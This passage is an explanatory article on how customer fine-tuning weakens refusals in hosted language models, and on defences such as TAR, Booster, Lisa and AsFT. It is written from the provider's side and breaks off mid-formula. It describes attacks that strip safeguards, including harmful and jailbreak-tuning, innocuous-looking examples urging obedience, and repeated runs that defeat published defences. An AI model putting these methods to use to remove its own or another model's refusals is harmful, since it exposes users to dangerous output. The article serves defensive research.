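# Keeping a hosted language model safe when customers fine-tune it: tamper-resistant training and reusable safety adapters

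## How hosted fine-tuning works and why it weakens refusals

In hosted fine-tuning, a company trains its language model further on a customer's examples, keeps the resulting model on its own machines, and uses it to answer the customer's requests. The customer might want replies in a house style, code for an in-house library, or a tutor for one school subject. The company, called the provider, holds the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. The model before any customer fine-tuning is called the base model.

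Providers train the base model to refuse harmful requests, but a customer's fine-tuning can undo that training. A hostile customer can do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident when a well-meaning customer fine-tunes on harmless examples, and that customer may never notice.

A language model first learns language and general knowledge, some of it dangerous, through pretraining on very large collections of text. Developers then train it on demonstrations of good answers, and usually also with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which further adjusts the weights based on people's judgements of the model's answers. Safety training is the part of this later training that rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, such as a request for malware. It gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but leaves most of the dangerous knowledge in place.

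Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An example consists of a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user's message u, and the answer a that the customer wants. Training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes those answers more likely:

minimise −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over only the customer's examples. If none of them shows a refusal, the loss doesn't increase when the model stops refusing.

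### Who controls what

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a service in which the customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job. OpenAI runs the training, stores the new weights and returns a name that the customer uses to call the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, the customer can also adjust the number of epochs (passes through the data) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. OpenAI will stop taking new self-serve jobs in January 2027, but Microsoft offers much the same service on its Azure cloud. There, the customer has exclusive use of the fine-tuned model and can delete it, but cannot download it.

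The provider can therefore inspect the data, change the training method, add its own examples, test the finished model, alter it before serving it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

The provider loses all of that control when the weights can be downloaded. Anyone with a copy can train it on any data, with any settings, and run it anywhere, and the provider can't test the result or withdraw it. Any protection then has to be built into the weights and withstand training that the provider never sees. Some services fall in between. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, trains open-weight models on the company's hardware and lets customers download the trained weights. Customers also control much more of the training, choosing the learning rate and the contents of every batch, as the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* points out.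 Safeguards that depend on the provider's control of training or serving offer little protection in such a service.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. This is a fair description of how easily a customer can strip out refusals, but it does not account for the powers a hosting provider still has after training.

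### Adapters

If training changes every weight for every customer, the provider has to store and load a full copy of the model for each of them. In 2021 Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a way round this, low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The base model stays frozen, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights, the adapter. For one weight matrix the formula is

W = W_base + BA

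Here W_base is the provider's original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W_base. The number r, the rank, is small. B starts out as all zeros, which means that training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour. (Implementations usually multiply BA by a fixed constant, which one can fold into B.)

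In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W_base has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so the adapter has 131,072, about 0.8% as many as W_base. A hundred customers' adapters for this layer have about 13.1 million entries in total, which is still fewer than W_base has.

For an input x, the layer computes W_base x + B(Ax). The provider can keep A and B separate and add their contribution at each request, which lets many customers share one copy of the base model. It can also merge the adapter into the base model by calculating BA once and adding it to W_base, after which the layer runs as fast as the original. Because adapters are matrices of matching shape, a provider can also add one to another, which makes it possible to train a safety adapter separately and combine it with a customer's.

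A rank-16 adapter can shift a layer's output along at most 16 independent directions. This limit doesn't guarantee safety, because refusals may depend on some of those directions.

### The evidence

Later work builds on the results that Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two safety-trained models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta offers for download. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

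| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with compliant answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that urge obedience, none openly harmful (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, harmless | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, harmless | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

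Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, the minimum that OpenAI's guide allows, cost less than $0.20. The same training on Llama took only five weight updates, whereas the model's safety training had taken a very large effort. The damage spread far beyond the training examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to nearly nine in ten test instructions that did not overlap with the training data.

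Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, the sort of data a customer with no bad intentions would use. One pass of training on either did much less harm than the ten bad examples, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still went from failing about one test in twenty to failing roughly a quarter or a third of them. The team used the officially recommended settings for Llama, so careless settings do not explain the result. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally increased the harm.

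Newer models than these two are also vulnerable. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The training was harsh and also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by almost 14 points, so a customer who checked the model's general ability would have noticed a problem. When they trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter instead, 100 examples did not weaken the Llama model's refusals (2.4% of answers were harmful), but with 5,000 examples the harmful share was 44.8%. An adapter seems to protect refusals only when the customer has little data.

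Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, have the widest evidence on harmless data. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main LoRA runs, Alpaca and Dolly each raised compliance by a median of 22 points, and a set of programming instructions raised it by 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, although the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Compliance also differed by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a provider cannot test a data set once and assume that every later run on it will be safe.

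It is unclear how far this carries over to the largest commercial models. Cao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with adapters, and the largest lost the least refusal when comparing each size's worst run. But three sizes of one family, none above 32 billion parameters, are weak evidence of a trend.

### Reading the scores

Most studies of safeguards report a harmful score or an attack success rate. Both names stand for the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model labels harmful:

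attack success rate = answers labelled harmful ÷ harmful prompts tested

Lower values indicate a safer model, though judge models do not always agree. Qi and colleagues also use the term "harmfulness score", but for the average grade on a scale from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate, shown in the table above, is closer to an attack success rate.

The safety figure should be reported with task accuracy, the fine-tuned model's score on the customer's own kind of task, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves. The safety figure alone can mislead, because a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense also produces few harmful answers. In Guo and colleagues' results, for example, the Llama model's attack success rate was a little lower after full training on 5,000 examples than after 100 (71.2% against 75.4%), but its MMLU score had dropped to 28%, close to the 25% earned by guessing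 among four options.

A fine-tuned model's rate of complying with harmful requests should also be reported alongside the base model's rate, because base models differ a lot. In Cao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and Mistral's Ministral-8B complied with 24.3%. A rate of 25% after fine-tuning would therefore be almost no change for Ministral but a large loss of safety for Llama. Both rates have to come from the same test. The same Llama model scored 6.2% with Guo and colleagues, who used different prompts and a different judge. Even the system prompt changes the result, which is why GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate ranges from 0% to 5.5% in the table. Qi and colleagues controlled for this by using the same system prompt before and after each training run.

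### Why harmless examples are enough

The training objective partly explains why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. Every example pairs a request with a helpful reply, so training makes the model more likely to start helping, and no examples teach it to refuse harmful requests. This may also be why general instructions do more damage than mathematics problems, since they teach the model to comply with requests of all kinds, while word problems teach something much narrower. In an example from Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,600 Alpaca examples and then answered a request for help with robbing a bank. When it was fine-tuned instead on the same amount of school mathematics, it still refused.

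An older explanation for weakened refusals is gradient conflict, which can make the problem worse, but removing it does not prevent the problem. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly improves the customer's answers. If that direction points partly against the one that strengthens refusal, refusal weakens as a side effect. If this were the only cause, a provider could keep refusals intact by dropping the conflicting examples. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The attack success rate was 52.7%, against 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A different selection method gave 66.7%, and a version of the model with extra safety training had a higher attack success rate with the selected examples than with random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

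Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of why avoiding the bad directions at the start is not sufficient. Close to the base model, the loss of a safety skill after a weight change Δθ is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the model's answers to safety prompts change as the weights move. In a few directions F is steep and in most it is nearly flat. A random change in a space of billions of dimensions would miss the steep directions almost completely, and on that view harmless training ought to be safe. But training does not follow a straight line. The customer's objective is itself curved, and the curvature can bend the path into the steep directions even if the first steps avoided them. Springer and colleagues prove that under these conditions the drift into the steep directions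 grows at least as the square of training time t. Since the loss depends on the square of the drift, it grows at least as t⁴. Early in training, twice as many steps multiply this lower bound by 16.

The proof assumes that the bend exists and that it points at refusal. Its strength depends on the data, and Cao and colleagues' runs on mathematics and medical data suggest that it is sometimes weak. So the theorem explains how harmless training can break refusals suddenly, but the measurements don't establish the paper's stronger claim that fragility is built into gradient descent.

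Cao and colleagues studied how fine-tuning weakens refusals using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained probes on each base model to tell harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token (word or word fragment) of the request, the probes separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, and the shift was larger in models that complied more. The information that a request was harmful was still present in the models, but it led to a refusal less often. The probes cannot show that the shift causes the compliance, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that it does.

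Guo and colleagues reach a similar view in a different way. After the 100-example training, ten refusal examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%, and after training on 5,000 harmless examples, it took 50. Ten examples could hardly reteach a model what counts as harmful, so the distinction must have survived. Their other main experiment is weaker evidence. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing, but those activations almost entirely determine the next token, so a high figure was to be expected.

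This is fairly good news for providers when fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident. If the customer's training has left the distinction in place, a small correction may reconnect it to refusal, and the provider would not have to repeat the original safety training.

### Careless, contaminated and hostile

Every customer of a hosted service sends the provider a file of examples and a request to train on it, but the customer may be in any of three quite different situations.

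A careless customer fine-tunes on harmless data without thinking about safety and accidentally makes the model less safe. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that builds a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the base model's safety training, and ends up with a tutor that produces harmful material well outside its lessons. Such a customer has no reason to object if the provider mixes refusal examples into the training data or repairs the model afterwards, unless task accuracy suffers.

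With contaminated data, an honest customer uploads a file that contains harmful examples. They may come from old chat logs or scraped text in which someone asked for something harmful and got it, or an outsider may have planted them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names this kind of injection as the most common assumption in research on attacks. Training on such a file is harmful fine-tuning through neglect, since the customer would gladly remove the bad examples if anyone pointed them out. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, ten harmful examples made up the entire file, so it did not measure how much effect ten would have among thousands of harmless ones.

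A hostile customer wants to remove the model's refusals. Li and colleagues describe this customer, in a closed service, as able only to upload data and observe what the finished model writes. Someone with the weights can do much more. But the customer fully controls the upload. The data can look innocent, as the examples urging obedience did, and if one file fails, the customer can study the model's answers and submit another. A safeguard that works on Alpaca has therefore not been tested against someone trying to defeat it.

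## Hardening the base model before customers train it

Before customers fine-tune a base model, the provider can train it a little further to make its refusals hard to remove. Every customer then builds on this hardened version. Researchers call the goal tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a safeguard can withstand while the model stays useful.

The provider hardens the base model once, which adds nothing to the cost of a customer's fine-tuning job. Because the protection stays in the weights even after they are downloaded, most of the research concerns open-weight models. A provider has to work out how much of that research applies to a hosted service.

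### TAR: training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. It has an inner loop, which plays the attacker, inside an outer loop, which plays the defender:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. It does not need to resist tampering yet.
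2. In the inner loop, the developer takes the current weights θ and fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The result is A(θ).
3. The developer measures how far the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy, and computes the change of weights that would reduce the failure.
4. In the outer loop, the developer applies that change to the original weights, together with a second change that protects general ability. The cycle then starts again with a fresh attack.

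As a formula, TAR looks for the weights that

minimise λ_TR · E_A[L_TR(A(θ))] + λ_keep · L_keep(θ)

Here E_A is the average over the simulated attacks, and L_TR is a loss that is low when the safeguard still works. It applies to the attacked weights A(θ), whereas ordinary safety training only looks at θ. The two λ values set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping general ability. The second loss has two parts:

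L_keep(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token of harmless text x. The other part increases with the difference between the model's internal activations h on that text and those of the starting model θ₀.

Step 3 is difficult because L_TR depends on θ through 64 training steps, and calculating exact derivatives through all of them may not be feasible. TAR therefore writes A(θ) as θ + δ, where δ is the attack's total change to the weights, and treats δ as if it did not depend on θ. The gradient at the attacked weights can then be used as the gradient for the original weights.

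The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximizing the attacker's own training loss for a safeguard that removes dangerous knowledge, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back, so an attacker who trained slightly longer would have succeeded. A loss that rewards the attacked model for being uncertain about the next token worked better, and eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated run. For refusals, they used a third loss, which rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a compliant answer.

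The main tests examined whether knowledge removed from Llama-3-8B-Instruct could be restored. Knowledge was measured with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, on which guessing would score 25%. The questions test expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Up to 26 simulated attackers tried to restore the knowledge using different data, optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes, each with 500 training steps by default. An earlier version of the paper used 28 attackers and attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

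| Subject removed | WMDP accuracy, no defence | WMDP accuracy, TAR after attacks | General accuracy, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Biosecurity accuracy climbed back to 61.3% with the best of four other methods, so TAR looked like a large advance, although it lowered the model's general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points.

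The results for refusal, which matter more here, were much weaker. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 8.1 to 6.3, which is a large drop for a method that still failed to stop most harmful requests.

TAR's resistance was also uneven when attackers trained adapters or used learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. The gap with adapters is awkward for a provider because they are the inexpensive way to serve many customers. Tamirisa and colleagues expected future work to close such gaps easily. They showed that training against a known weakness can patch it, but the provider would still have to think of the attack before the customer does.

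### Booster: making harmful steps less effective

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, designed their method for hosted fine-tuning. They assume that a customer's file mixes harmful examples with harmless ones, and that the provider cannot separate them. The provider has two data sets of its own, one that pairs harmful requests with refusals and one that pairs them with compliant answers. If f(θ) is the model's loss on the refusals and h(θ) its loss on the compliant answers, Booster looks for the weights that

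minimise f(θ) + λ [h(θ) − h(θ − α ∇h(θ) / ‖∇h(θ)‖)]

The first term is ordinary safety training. The expression in brackets is how much one simulated step of harmful training, of length α, would lower the harmful loss h. If the step lowers h from 2.0 to 1.8 and λ is 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Training therefore favours weights from which a harmful step lowers h only slightly.

Each Booster update needs three gradients: one for the refusals, one for the harmful data, and one for the harmful data after the simulated step. Like TAR, Booster uses an approximation to avoid computing second derivatives. It needs less compute than TAR because it simulates one step instead of 64, but its objective is narrower. It slows the model's learning from harmful data but doesn't directly optimize how the model behaves after a long attack.

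Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama2-7B. In their test, a customer trains the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, but some of the training data is harmful. The table gives the model's harmful score after this training.

| Customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 21.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7% | 8.3% |
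| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7% | 25.5% |
| 500 examples, 10% harmful | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3% | 50.9% |

Booster did not reduce task accuracy, which was 93.2% with it and 93.1% without it in the run with 1,000 examples and 10% harmful data. The method also worked on Qwen2-7B, where the harmful score fell from 25.5% to 1.6%. But the protection weakens as the amount of harmful data increases, as expected of a method that slows learning without stopping it.

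Booster helped less when the customer trained on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. It lowered the harmful score only from 40.7% to 36.7%, while Lisa, a method that acts during the customer's run, lowered it to 14.3%. The kind of data or the length of the run may explain the weaker result. At the stated settings, the AlpacaEval run took about 7,000 steps and the film-review run 2,000.

Booster is also sensitive to its settings. With λ at 20 the harmful score was 5.2%, but at 100 it was 77.2%, far worse than without Booster. Increasing the simulated step length α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the score from 8.3% to 72.4%. A provider that applied the published settings to a different base model could make that model less safe, and would only find out by testing it.

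### The durability study

TAR's designers chose the attacks that it had to withstand, as do the designers of most hardening methods. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked how much the results depended on such choices in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They re-tested the knowledge-removing version of TAR, along with RepNoise, which trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. RepNoise's designers had reported that the hardened model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

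One change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the training data. The original RepNoise code kept the examples in a fixed order, so a repeated attack always gave the same result. With shuffling, they ran each attack five times and looked at the worst run, which matters because an attacker can retry and needs only one success. At two of the three learning rates, that run left the hardened model almost as harmful as an attacked Llama-2 without RepNoise. Qi and colleagues also repeated three of TAR's published attacks five times each. TAR's designers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third restored biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, each of the three reached more than 60% at least once, close to the undefended model's score.

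Replacing the designers' training code with a widely used standard library made the attacks more reliable, as did slightly changing the learning-rate schedule. This is partly due to how TAR works. In some attacks, the first few training steps on the TAR model produced enormous gradients, which the researchers suspect destabilized the attacker's training. TAR had made the model harder to train, but an attacker who kept training stable could recover most of the knowledge.

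The first TAR model that the designers released still had some of its biosecurity knowledge. It scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, no better than guessing, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format. A second release no longer had this weakness, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

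The second release had other side effects that the original tests missed. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. It also answered 18.8% of one set of harmful requests harmfully before anyone had attacked it, up from 4.3%. Training the model to lose one kind of dangerous knowledge had weakened its refusals in general, probably in much the same way as a customer's harmless fine-tuning does.

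Qi and colleagues suggest that a hardening method could be useful even if it claimed only limited protection. They compare this to a rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes but doesn't cover longer attacks. Even a method that only prevented accidental safety loss would be worth having. However, the two methods they examined failed within the limits their designers had set.

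### TamperBench

The durability study examined only two methods, and other teams went on testing their own methods in their own ways. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same set of attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights that the designers of each method had released.

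Every model faced nine classes of attack. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one updating all the weights and the other training only an adapter, and two did the same with harmful data. A fifth used harmful data in another language. Three used "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model to comply when a prompt contains a certain pattern. The ninth left the weights unchanged and disturbed the model's internal representations while it answered.

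For each model and each of eight fine-tuning attacks, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. A ninth attack ran with fixed settings because a search would have taken too much compute. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A model that began at 45%, for example, had to stay above about 40.5%. Without this cap, the search can pick models that are too damaged to be much use to an attacker. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 59% to 18%.

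StrongREJECT measured harm by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The result is an average score, so 0.8 does not mean that 80% of answers were harmful.

The worst attack on each of the 21 models pushed its harmfulness score above 0.74. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, that score was between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, but plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as damaging, with a mean score of 0.82 for full training and 0.81 for adapters, so using an adapter weakens the attack only slightly. The smallest models scored somewhat lower, mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. In a shorter trial with larger models, harmful adapter training took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than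 the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families.

Of the five hardened models, only TAR clearly reduced the worst case, by 0.12 from the 0.88 of undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After malicious attacks it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, against 10% for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, and few customers would pay to fine-tune a model that weak. Answers in the wrong format explain only a small part of the gap, since the score rose only to 0.24 when a judge model accepted those answers as well.

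Hossain and colleagues implemented seven hardening methods themselves, including TAR and Booster, in case the released models were poor examples of their methods. They applied each method to three base models. Under malicious attacks on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the averages for Booster and three other methods were within 0.04 of the undefended average. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two methods reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the attacked models were still harmful.

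### A weaker attack

In these attacks, the attacker owns the weights and can train on purely harmful data with any settings. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, which trained an adapter for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. With 16 examples per step, that comes to at most 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. They searched for the best settings for this attack against each undefended model, tuned the defence against the resulting attack, and then searched again for the best settings against the defended model.

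Under these limits, tuned Booster cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A simplified version of TAR, which simulates a single attack step, cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neither defence helped against the full-strength adapter attack, after which harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both. Tuning reduced the defences' side effects in most cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 after tuning.

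An attack through a hosted service may well be closer to the weakened attack than to the full one. This is an inference, because Hossain and colleagues attacked open weights directly, not through a provider's service. A host can cap the number of training steps and the learning rate, and screen the data so that few openly harmful examples get through. A customer who wanted to try 40 combinations of settings would have to submit 40 jobs, all visible to the provider.

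The cap on the learning rate is probably as important as the cap on steps. In Booster's film-review test, the protection held for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. TamperBench's attackers could choose rates up to a hundred times higher, and 64 steps were then enough to do serious damage to the undefended models. *Antidote* (2025), which shares two authors with Booster, reports that a large learning rate or many passes through the data can easily defeat existing defences. A host controls both settings and could refuse dangerous values.

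This approach has limits. An honest customer making three passes through 5,000 examples, at 16 examples per step, needs about 940 steps, far more than 64. Screening catches only data that look harmful, and the examples urging obedience did not look harmful. *Panacea* (2025) reports that hardened models can still learn harmful content within a few fine-tuning steps.

The gap between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B suggests that results on one model may not carry over to another. In their survey's own experiments, Li and colleagues also found that a defence's effect depends on the model's architecture and earlier safety training. A provider would have to tune and test Booster on its own base model, and again on each new one.

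If the inference is right, hardening is most useful for contaminated data with only a few harmful examples, as long as the provider keeps the training short and gentle. There is little evidence on careless customers who train on harmless data. In TamperBench, one of the five hardened Llama models, which used a method called CRL, had an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The team found no benefit from RSN-Tune, a method designed for this problem, even when using its designers' code. Hardening might make a hostile customer need more attempts, but no published result justifies relying on it alone.

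### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods try to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the dangerous material before the model could learn it. They filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents, while the other version used a small classifier to recheck some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training and did not harm the models' other abilities.

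The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the hardening methods that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the comparison methods but did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning, which takes good data. The 24,453 documents used in the attack came from a project that cost more than $200,000. In a hosted service, the attacker would also have to upload such a collection to the provider, which should make the attack easier to spot than one that needs ten examples.

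But filtering the training data does not protect a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which need no special facts. A customer could still fine-tune a filtered model to write threats or fraudulent emails.

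A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given in the prompt or finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking, a hardening method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider that keeps the weights could benefit from the model's ability to use outside information by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. The provider has to plan the filtering before pretraining, so a company that hosts a model someone else has trained cannot add it later.

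## Constraining the customer's training run

A provider that hosts the training can also change how the model learns from the customer's data. This works on a model that has already finished its safety training, so the provider needs no specially hardened version, but it must repeat the extra work for every job. The provider also still needs safeguards at other stages, because Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks on another.

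Most of the methods add a second term to the customer's loss:

minimise L_cust(θ) + λ · R(θ)

L_cust is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples. R is a penalty that rises as the model loses its refusals or moves away from the base model, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. At λ = 0, training is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very high λ the model should barely learn the customer's task. The methods differ mostly in what R measures.

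### Adding refusals

SafeInstruct, which Bianchi and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the simplest method. The provider adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's file and trains on the mixture. R is then the loss on these refusals, so the training objective penalizes the model if it stops refusing. Adding more refusals increases the weight of R, as raising λ would.

In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) alternate between the two kinds of data instead of mixing them. They first tried plain alternation on Llama2-7B, with film reviews as the customer's task and 10% harmful data. The harmful score was 51.6% with no steps on refusals, 48.4% with a tenth of the steps on refusals, and 46.0% with half. A provider would prefer the smaller share, because every refusal step adds to the cost of the job.

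Huang and colleagues suspected that the weights were drifting. During a long stretch on the customer's data, they travel far from where the last stretch on refusals left them. Lisa therefore adds a penalty on that distance, and repeats two stages:

1. For K₁ steps, minimise L_safe(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ_prev‖²
2. For K₂ steps, minimise L_cust(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

L_safe is the loss on the refusals, θ_prev is the weights at the last switch, and ρ corresponds to λ. The penalty lowered the harmful score by up to 6.5 points more than alternation alone and reduced task accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

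Huang and colleagues also prove that if ρ is large enough, the process settles at a point where the gradients of the two losses cancel out. The theorem guarantees that training is stable, but not that the model is safe. If the customer's file contains harmful examples, L_cust rewards compliance, so the process settles at a compromise between refusing and complying.

### Limiting how far the model moves

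Other methods penalise movement away from the base model and need no refusal examples during the run. LDIFS, from Mukhoti and colleagues, compares the internal activations h of the model in training with those of the original model θ₀:

minimise L_cust(θ) + λ ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

TAR uses a very similar term to protect general ability. This penalty lets the weights change as long as the model's internal processing stays close to what it was.

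Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, penalise movement in some directions and not in others. They subtract the weights of the model before safety training from its weights afterwards, and call the difference the alignment direction. If C is the matrix that projects a weight change ΔW onto this direction, AsFT looks for the weights that

minimise L_cust + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖²

The customer's training can move the model's weights freely along the alignment direction, but a penalty discourages movement in any other direction. In three models, Yang and colleagues could push the weights 13 to 67 times further along the alignment direction than along a harmful one before safety failed.

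The other argument for the method is weaker. Weight changes from harmful training were almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. But random directions were nearly perpendicular too, at 0.0085, as almost any two directions are in a space this large. The penalty may therefore apply to most of the weight changes from a customer's training, harmful or not.

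When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 news-sorting examples, 10% of them harmful, AsFT lowered its harmful score from 73.6% to 15.2% without reducing task accuracy. To use AsFT, the provider needs the model's weights from before safety training. A company that trained the model has them, and many developers of open-weight models publish both versions. Without them, the provider can estimate a harmful direction from harmful data, but this protects less well. Across five sizes of customer file, the average harmful score on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 3.2% with AsFT, 9.0% with the estimated direction and 14.8% with no defence.

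*SaLoRA* (2025) builds the constraint into the adapter, so it needs no penalty. A layer's weights become

W = W′ + CBA

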